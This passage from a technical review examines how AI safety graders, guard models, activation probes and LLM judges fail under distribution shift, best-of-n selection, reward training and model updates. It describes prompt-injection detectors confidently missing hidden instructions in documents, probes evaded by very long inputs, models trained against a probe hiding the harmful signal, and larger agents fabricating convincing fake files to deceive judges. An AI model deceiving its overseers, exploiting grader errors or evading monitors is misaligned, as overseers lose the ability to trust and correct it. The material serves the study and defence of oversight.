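The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of LlamaGuard's 26-point drop, but little of Qwen3Guard's. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the new prompts, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. It had caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set.

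Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training, but notes that the data can't prove this. The new prompts also differed from the public ones in that many presented a request as business or research, and Young wrote them expecting them to get through. One was a question about how to access a company's vendor database, which a guard without further context could reasonably allow. The results are good evidence that sensitivity can fall sharply on requests framed as innocent, but not that it would fall by the same amount on real traffic.

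Young recommends judging guards by how well they generalise, but a stable error profile is useful only if the error rates are also reasonably low. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised best, falling 6.5 points, and the mix alone can nearly explain that fall. Yet it caught only half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones, which gives a J of 0.16.

### Probes on long inputs

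The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini failed for a reason that is easy to trace. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a simple probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j.$$

Suppose the probe flags a prompt if its average token score is above 0, and a harmful request consists of 100 tokens that score +5 each, while all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2, and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, and the probe doesn't flag it, because there are too few harmful tokens to raise the average above 0.

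The repair is to average over short stretches of text and use the highest result. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests calculates a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the maximum. In the example, the highest window scores +5 whatever the length of the prompt. The table compares this probe with others and with prompted Gemini models that read the text itself:

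| Grader | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum over windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over single tokens, used only after training | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum over single tokens, 20 scores per token | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

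Two of the repairs missed no long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long inputs. Unlike an average, a maximum is more likely to trigger a false alarm on a longer text, which has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each stretch of harmless text had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off, independently of the rest, a text with 1,000 stretches would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one with 900,000 stretches 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens makes false alarms less likely, because a single stray token has less influence.

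Training on long inputs also reduces missed attacks. A probe that weights tokens by their apparent importance missed 88% of long attacks after training only on short prompts, and 1.3% after training on long ones. But the long inputs made training 22 times as expensive.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate stayed about the same without any such repair. Kramár and colleagues attribute the robustness of language models to their generality, but that can't fully explain it, because Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks. The short and long attacks were different requests, so small differences between their error rates may not be due to length.

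The windowed probe solved the problem of length, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of requests disguised within a story, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade. The probe scores every input and classifies those with very low or very high scores, and Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

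### Confident misses

A cascade works only if the probe is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined whether this holds for three detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a language model reads, such as an email. Biswas set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it for other kinds of input.

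The share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors did best on standalone jailbreak prompts, which resemble their training data, and worst on instructions that sit inside documents and change a model's behaviour without using harmful words. They had already missed 53% to 84% of attacks in the collection that Biswas used to set the cut-offs, so the shift did not cause all of the failures.

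When the detectors missed an attack, their average confidence that the text was safe was at least 99% in every condition with enough misses to measure. Most of this follows from the detectors' low cut-offs, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. If a detector flags everything that scores above 0.004, any attack it misses must score below that, which means the detector's stated confidence that it is safe is more than 99.6%. A system that sends only mid-range scores for a second opinion would still never send these attacks.

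The usual calibration error can be low even when a detector misses attacks. One detector had a calibration error of only 0.06 on a set of documents in which 7% contained harmful instructions. On that 7%, its score fell short of 1 by an average of 0.91, but because these documents were rare, they added only about 0.07 × 0.91 = 0.06 to the total.

Biswas calls the detector severely miscalibrated on attacks, but even a perfectly calibrated detector can have a large gap on them. A detector that gave every document a score of 7% would be perfectly calibrated on this set and have a gap of 0.93 on the attacks. The actual detector's low calibration error does depend on the share of documents that contain attacks. If half of the documents contained attacks and the scores stayed the same, the error would rise to about 0.4 or more.

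Biswas also tested a prompted language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. It missed 81% of the behaviour-changing instructions, but its AUROC was 0.91, so it usually scored them higher than harmless documents. Another detector, ProtectAI-v2, missed 69% but had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. Someone with some labelled examples of the new attacks could greatly improve the language model's detection by lowering its cut-off, but no cut-off would make ProtectAI-v2 useful on these documents.

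### Graders that kept their accuracy

A grader tends to keep its accuracy if its verdict does not depend on what has changed in the cases. The windowed probe worked on long inputs because a ten-token window scores much the same in a short text as in a long one. The same idea can help when grading stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot because their reasoning is more convincing.

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a grader in which a language model extracts facts from an AI agent's work and a formal solver works out whether those facts break a rule. In tests of whether agents had been deceptive, ordinary prompted judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and explanations. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent, even when a model with 7 billion parameters judged one with 72 billion. The approach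 requires a rule that can be stated formally, and a fake file could still defeat it by misleading the model that extracts the facts.

If no program can check the reasoning, another model may be able to find flaws in it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions to coding problems or visual puzzles. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve 29% of the puzzles itself, judged Opus 4.6, which could solve 61%. The judge read the solver's defence of its answer, either alone or with comments from a critic that could agree or disagree.

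In three of the five pairs, the critic lowered the judge's rate of passing wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge's rate of rejecting correct answers stayed about the same. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often repeated the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

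Comparing answers may also be more robust than scoring them one at a time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used older models as judges to predict the performance of 16 newer ones. Predictions from pairwise comparisons were more accurate than those from separate scores. The squared prediction errors of the two methods differed by a median of 0.78, while switching among the three strongest older judges changed the error by a median of 0.30. Pairwise comparisons may be more accurate because a judge that is too lenient with persuasive answers is lenient with both answers in a pair, so some of the error cancels. The advantage may not hold if the judge wrote one of the answers, since Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than when judges marked one criterion at a time.

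## Changes caused by training against a grader or updating it

Using a grader can change the cases it grades. If developers select a model's answers by score, or train the model to earn higher scores, the answers shift towards those the grader rates highly, including those it overrates. The grader changes when its owner replaces or retrains it, and the true labels change when people revise the grading standard.

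### Why high scores attract the grader's mistakes

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are plainly wrong, and a grader scores them 2 out of 10. Another 39% are right and score 8. The remaining 1% are wrong in a way that the grader overrates, and they score 9. With a cut-off of 5, the grader passes every right answer and one in 61 wrong answers, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.98 on a random sample of the model's answers.

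A developer now generates $n$ answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-$n$ sampling. If the answers are independent, at least one is overrated with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, and the developer then always keeps an overrated answer. The developer keeps a right answer if no answer is overrated and at least one is right, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.6^n$.

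| Answers generated | Average score of the one kept | Kept answer is right | Kept answer is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 39% | 1% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 83% | 4% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 8.6 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | about 0% | about 100% |

Selecting answers by the grader's score helps at first because it removes the plainly wrong ones. With ten answers per question, almost all of those are already gone, and the score can rise further only when an overrated answer replaces a right one. With 100 answers per question, the score is even higher, but picking an answer at random would give slightly better results.

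The grader does not change, and its specificity on a random sample of the model's answers is still 0.98. But with 100 answers per question, nearly every wrong answer that is selected is an overrated one, so the grader's specificity and Youden's J on the selected answers are both about 0. A check set of 500 random answers would have contained only about five overrated ones.

Selection has this effect only because the grader's errors differ from one answer to another. If the grader scored every answer one point too high, the ranking would stay the same, so the developer would make the same choices.

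Training on the score works in a similar way. Developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. The best possible result of such training gives each answer $x$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its probability under the reference model, $r(x)$ is its score and $\beta$, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. A low temperature lets the model move further. In the example, a temperature of 1 gives 93% right answers and 6% overrated ones. A temperature of 0.25 gives 42% and 58%.

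Training can also find grader mistakes that are too rare for best-of-$n$ sampling to turn up. If only one answer in a million were overrated, 100 samples would rarely include one. But at a temperature of 0.05, nearly all of the trained model's answers would be overrated, according to the formula.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse mathematically a simplified case in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in normally distributed data. A reward model with a small average error on the reference model's outputs can still produce a bad trained model, because training weights outputs exponentially by their scores, so errors on the highest-scoring outputs matter most. Lowering the temperature concentrates the trained model on better outputs but also amplifies the reward model's errors. Their bounds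 therefore give a range of acceptable temperatures, which is narrower if the reward model is fitted using weights from an imperfect stand-in for the true reward.

### Over-optimisation and a correction for it

The result is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off or falls. Tracking this with human judges is expensive because they would have to grade new answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained a smaller reward model to imitate it and could then compare the two models' scores at any point in training.

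*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as covariate shift. The reward model learns from pairs of answers by the original model, then scores answers by a model that training keeps changing. More of the same data would not solve the problem, because a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, and the closest fit to those preferences on the old answers is generally not the closest fit on the new ones.

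Their correction retrains the reward model on the old pairs without collecting new labels. It gives each pair of answers $a$ and $b$ the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)},$$

so a pair counts for more if the current model is more likely to write those answers. If each answer has become twice as likely, the pair gets four times the weight. The human preference between two given answers does not appear in the formula because it is assumed to stay the same.

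Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model once per 100,000 training samples, because retraining it after every small update would be impractical. On a summarisation task, the small model Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 17.8% of the time before training against the reward model. Standard training raised that to 62.9%, and retraining the reward model twice during training raised it to 73.6%. The method also beat standard training with larger models and on a chatbot task, where the gains were only about three percentage points.

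It is less clear how much of this comes from the reweighting, because the method also changes the penalty to measure distance from the most recent stage of the model instead of the original one. In a separate single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, the new penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the gain came without any correction to the reward model.

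The weights were also nearly equal. Extreme weights make an estimate unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a million times more likely would then count for only 1.4% more than before, and one that had become $10^{40}$ times more likely for about 10% more. (Such ratios can occur, because the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens.)

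All of the judges in these experiments were models. Replacing the gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano in one test gave similar results, but neither judge's scores establish that people would prefer the summaries. Reweighting also can't correct a kind of mistake that the old pairs don't contain. If one answer in a million is overrated, a set of 100,000 pairs will probably contain none to give more weight to.

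### Calibration during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a grader's errors while another model trained on its scores. They work for FuturixAI, which built the grader. The grader is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives a probability that an answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models gave to mathematics problems, then froze it.

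Agnihotri and Kapoor then used the grader to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on mathematics problems for 100 steps. They checked the model's 25,600 answers against an answer key that had no influence on training. The grader's expected calibration error over those answers was 0.074. They also ran the same training with a second grader, built on the same language model as the first, that took its probabilities from that model's ordinary next-word predictions. The second grader's calibration error was 0.141.

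The new grader's average score stayed four to six percentage points below the share of correct answers. If the model had been learning to exploit the grader, the score should have risen above that share. On a separate test, the answers grew from 837 tokens to about 1,050. They grew by the same amount when the model trained on the answer key itself, so the extra length was probably not a way to exploit the grader.

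Better calibration did not clearly produce a better model. The model's test accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new grader, to 75.5% with the other grader, and to 76.9% with the answer key. The 1.3-point gap between the two graders is within the noise of a single run. The gap is small partly because the model learns from differences among eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

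The grader overestimated how often answers to harder problems were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the model on 1,758 problems that it had originally solved in at most three of eight attempts. On average, the grader assigned answers a 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. With a cut-off of 0.5, it passed 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so only about 58% of the answers it passed were right.

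A change in the base rate could explain much of this. In the calibration set, 36% of the answers were right. A probability fitted at that rate will tend to be too low where more answers are right, as in the first run, and too high where fewer are, as in the second. If nothing else had changed, the owner could multiply the odds of each verdict by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old,

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36,$$

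and an answer that had received 50% would get 27%. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers instead, but they did not try this during training. On computer code, where the grader was also poorly calibrated, 100 new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

Neither run showed any sign that the model had learned to fool the grader, and the share of wrong answers that passed stayed steady on the hard problems. But the runs were short and used one random seed and a small model. A kind of mistake that turns up once in 100,000 answers would probably not have appeared among 25,600, so one could still appear in a longer run or with a more capable model.

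### Models trained against a probe

Training a model against a probe can hide what the probe detects instead of removing it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes language models trained to get low harmfulness scores from a probe. When the probe was frozen, the model's activations shifted until the probe no longer detected the harmful signal. When the researchers updated the probe during training, or fitted a new one from scratch after each update, a simple probe could still detect it. Low scores from an old probe are therefore poor evidence that such training has worked, and a probe fitted to the current model is a better test.

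### New versions of judges and guards

Updating a grader can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. Suppose the owner of the answer-marker, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, replaces it with a better one that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9. If half the answers are correct, the pass rate falls from 60% to 52.5%. Anyone who compared this month's pass rate with last month's would think that the answers had got worse.

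In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's model as judges on four sets of labelled cases. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and also brought a significant gain on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. No other step between neighbouring versions made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

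From the smallest Qwen3 judge to the largest, accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMBar but slipped from 78% to 77% on PandaLM. The smallest Qwen3 also had more position bias, reversing 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. It was much more easily influenced by meaningless padding too, so replacing it could change how a long-winded model ranks against a concise one.

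Two versions of a judge can have similar accuracy and still disagree often. If each is right on 85% of comparisons but they make their mistakes on different cases, they will disagree on 30% of comparisons. The significance test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of cases that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new judge got right, so it can find no difference even if both numbers are large. Regrading a fixed set of answers with both versions would reveal the disagreements.

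In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), Ming, Chen and colleagues retrained the security company Sangfor's guard model over six rounds, from version 0 to version 6, and tested every version. Each round began with a threat that the guard had missed in customers' traffic. Language models wrote about 4,000 training examples of the threat and of harmless look-alikes. The company then trained a new guard from the same starting model on the data kept from every round so far.

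The table gives each version's F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a version's sensitivity and the share of its flags that are correct.

| New threat | Version 0 | First version trained on it | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
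| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each round fixed the threat it targeted, and later rounds did not undo the fix. The first column probably exaggerates the guard's general weakness, because the company chose these threats after version 0 had let them through. The guard's scores on six general safety benchmarks changed much less between the first version and the last, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.

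The F1 scores don't show how different version 0's errors were on role-play and gambling. On role-play, it caught 97% of harmful requests but flagged 67% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.31. On gambling, it caught only 43% of harmful requests and flagged 18% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.25. The J values are close, but the F1 scores are 84 and 52, because F1 doesn't count harmless requests that were correctly passed.

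Retraining also changed the guard's error rates on threats it had not yet learned. Its F1 on LogicBreak, a published attack that rewrites requests in logical notation, fell from 78.2 in version 1 to 70.8 in version 2, whose new data concerned misinformation about territory. In the fifth round, an extra training stage raised the score on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4 but lowered the score on mathematical notation, which came up only in the next round, from 73.2 to 68.7. A check limited to the threats in the training data would have missed both declines, so each version's error rates should be measured separately, including on threats that the update did not target.

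### Judges that return no score

A change in settings alone can disable a grader. Reasoning models write hidden working before they answer, and this counts towards their output token limit. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts. None returned a valid score with a limit of 16 tokens, but with a limit of 500 they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores respectively and perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

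The model returned an empty reply instead of an error message, so the result depended on how the software reading it handled empty replies. Leong's program scored them as 1, meaning unsafe. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an early screen seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, which Leong at first attributed to how developers had trained them. Software that treated empty replies as safe would accept every prompt, and J is 0 in both cases.

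The problems caused by a moderate token limit can be harder to notice. With o3, half of the replies to simple harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, whereas only 13% of the harmful ones received a score. If the software treated missing scores as safe, the judge could flag at most 13% of the harmful prompts, although a trial run on harmless prompts would have shown almost no missing scores. The harmful prompts were also longer and contained strange text, so harmfulness itself may not be why they needed more tokens. Leong recommends counting an empty reply as a failure of the judge, not as a verdict.

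### Updating the model that a probe reads

Updating a language model can make a probe outdated, even if the probe and the texts stay the same, because the update changes the activations the probe takes as input.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. A very small disturbance to the embeddings, of size 0.02, which they equate to turning each embedding by about one degree, lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier still made most of its errors with more than 80% confidence.

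The figure of one degree is wrong for the random noise in the experiment. According to the paper's equations, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. The embedding itself has length 1, and the total length of the noise is about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60.$$

Random noise in 896 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so adding it rotates the embedding by about $\arctan 0.60 \approx 31$ degrees. The paper's own signal-to-noise calculation also counts the noise in all 896 coordinates.

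One degree does fit another version of the experiment, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. But this should hardly affect the AUROC, because it adds the same amount to every score from a linear classifier. The ranking would change only slightly, when the embeddings are rescaled afterwards. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that every kind of disturbance brought the AUROC close to 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with their equations.

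A more basic limitation is that the experiment used artificial noise instead of a real update. The paper acknowledges that this noise may not resemble a real update, and it lists the size of real changes as an open question. The experiment supports the general point that a classifier can fail while staying confident, but it does not show that every update is likely to break one.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained several probes on openly available models and kept them fixed while the models changed. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, often made the probes unreliable. Probes that detect private information degraded most, while those that detect whether a model is refusing or complying were fairly stable, even when the fine-tuning had targeted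 refusals.

Duan could use features available before deployment to predict which probes would deteriorate. An owner with few labels could therefore start by checking the most vulnerable probes. Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after any fine-tuning and using a label-free method to realign them with the new activations.

A probe's design also affects how well it works after the model is updated. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe a text by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. If an update moves all the activations together, these similarities may change little. After Qwen models were fine-tuned on examples of refusals, a probe that used anchors across the whole model held up better than a standard one. A probe of this kind also transferred from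 a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, with an AUROC of 0.948 on a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model.

Some signals last through much longer training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will get a task right. A probe trained on an early version of the model, at step 200,000 of its training, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. This is evidence that a probe can remain useful after a model's weights change. The paper goes too far in concluding that the relation between activations and success is an invariant property of the model's architecture, since an AUROC of 0.75 leaves many mistakes and the result covers only a few models.

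A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee stable error rates, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Suppose a probe's scores average −1 on harmless texts and +1 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With a cut-off of 0, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.92, but sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 50%. The owner could restore the old rates by moving the cut-off to 1, but only after noticing that the scores had shifted.

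### Changes in the standard

The true labels can change too, which is the concept shift described earlier. One cause is grading itself. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), watched people build automated graders for language-model outputs and observed what they called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out their criteria as they grade, and some criteria occurred to them only after they had seen a particular kind of output.

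A check set can contain labels from two different standards if the labeller's standard changes partway through. For example, someone might label 200 answers and decide after the first 100 that an unsupported claim should count as a failure. If ten of the early passes contain such claims, a grader that applied the final standard perfectly would appear to be wrong on 5% of the set. The problem is worse if the first 100 answers came from an old model and the rest from a new one, because the new model would face the stricter standard. Labelling the answers in random order would spread the inconsistency over both models, and relabelling the early answers would remove it.

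Answer keys can contain mistakes, even though they look more stable than human criteria. SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, runs tests on a model's code to decide whether the model has fixed a problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

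In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, and its final answer was right on 49. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on two of 50 questions. A model that answers 25 questions correctly, including one of those two, will have 26 answers marked wrong, of which 25 are actually wrong. A model that answers 49 correctly, including both, will have three marked wrong, of which only one actually is. With the same key, a "wrong" mark is correct 96% of the time for the first model and 33% for the second.

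When a strong model's answers are marked wrong, people have good reason to recheck them. Rechecking only those answers can raise a model's score but never lower it, because it misses wrong answers that match a mistaken answer key. A fair audit would also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, and then regrade the earlier models with the corrected key.

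## Estimating accuracy on new cases from few or no labels

Someone using an AI grader wants to know what share of a new model's answers are correct. The grader has marked all of them, but the user has true labels only for an old check set and can get few or no new ones. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same as on the old set, the user can calculate the share of correct answers from the pass rate with simple algebra, but if they have changed, this correction can make the estimate less accurate than the raw pass rate.

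### Correcting the pass rate

Write $p$ for the pass rate and, as before, $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $b$ for the base rate, which here is the share of answers that are correct. Correct passes and wrong passes add up to

$$p = s\,b + (1-c)(1-b) = J\,b + (1-c),$$

and solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{p + c - 1}{J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. If half the answers in a set are correct, the marker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of the set, and the formula gives the true share of correct answers, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 50%. A marker with these error rates should pass between 30% and 90% of any large set of answers, so a pass rate well outside that range would mean the error rates have changed.

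The raw pass rate overstates the share of correct answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%. At 75%, the marker wrongly fails 7.5% of all answers and wrongly passes another 7.5%, so the errors cancel and the pass rate is exactly right.

The correction magnifies sampling error because it divides by $J$. With $n$ graded answers and a check set of $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is about

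$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-b)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + b^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to estimate how often six models won comparisons in Chatbot Arena. The correction removed most of the bias, but the 95% confidence intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The check set was a random tenth of the same comparisons, so this experiment did not test the correction under distribution shift.

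Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It measures how far the pass rate on the check set exceeds the share of correct answers there, then subtracts that excess from the pass rate on the new cases:

$$b_{\text{new}} \approx p_{\text{new}} - (p_{\text{check}} - b_{\text{check}}).$$

If the grader passes 60% of a check set that is 50% correct, its pass rate is ten points too high, and the owner subtracts ten points from later pass rates. A tuned version, PPI++, estimates $b_{\text{new}}$ as $b_{\text{check}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{check}})$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. The best value is close to 0 for a grader with a low $J$.

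Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the check set is a random sample of the cases of interest. For the marker, with half the answers correct, 200 labels and a very large number of unlabelled answers, their formulas give these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
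|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±8.9 points |
| The 200 labels alone, without the marker | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | ±5.5 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for the correction to do better, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a $J$ of at least 0.71, even at the most favourable base rate, one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The case for the correction is therefore that it can use labels from a different population.

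### What each method assumes

Lee and colleagues compare five estimates by what has to stay the same between the check set and the new cases. The last column below shows each estimate for the marker when 25% of the answers in the check set and 50% of the new answers are correct, and the marker's error profile is the same for both.

| Estimate | What has to hold | Result (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
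| Raw pass rate | Wrong passes and wrong fails cancel | 60% |
| Share correct in the check set | Same base rate | 25% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Same average gap between verdict and label | 40% |
| Average of predictive values | Same predictive values | 32% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Same sensitivity and specificity | 50% |

The fourth method weights each new pass by the share of check-set passes that were right, and each new fail by the share of check-set fails that should have passed. In simulations with a fixed error profile, Lee and colleagues found that only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased as the check set's base rate varied. These simulations test pure label shift, the only kind of shift the correction is designed for.

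Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed the result with real preference data. Their method refines the fourth one by learning from labels how much each judge score is worth. When the check set matched the test set, its typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen. But when they changed the share of positive cases in the check set from about half to 30% or 70%, their method was off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below one point.

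The position reverses if the error profile moves. Suppose the marker's specificity was 0.7 on the check set but is 0.5 on the new answers, 80% of which are correct. Its sensitivity is still 0.9. The raw pass rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.82,$$

which is only two points too high. The owner, who still believes the old specificity, "corrects" it to (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.87, which is seven points too high. Prediction-powered inference with the old, half-correct check set would give 0.72, which is eight points too low.

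With the same change in specificity, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less accurate than the raw pass rate if between about 63% and 89% of the new answers are correct, and more accurate otherwise. The owner can't tell which case applies without knowing the share of new answers that are correct, which is what the estimate is meant to find.

### Two models and one check set

Fiedler derives how far a borrowed error profile throws off the correction. If the new cases differ from the check set by $\Delta s$ in sensitivity and $\Delta c$ in specificity, the error in the estimate is

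$$\frac{b\,\Delta s - (1-b)\,\Delta c}{J_{\text{check}}}.$$

In the example above, this is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.067. The same drop in specificity would double this value if $J$ on the check set were 0.3.

The problem is more serious when two models share a check set. Both corrected scores then use the same specificity, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the estimated gap between the models is the gap in their pass rates divided by $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, the correction can enlarge the raw gap but never change its sign.

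Fiedler tested this on the multiple-choice questions described earlier, which come from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Qwen 2.5 7B played the incumbent model with existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B the challenger with none. On biology, Gemma 3 was really ahead by 0.048, but both judges recognised its correct answers less often than Qwen's. The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's lead, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
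|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared check set | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | 0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

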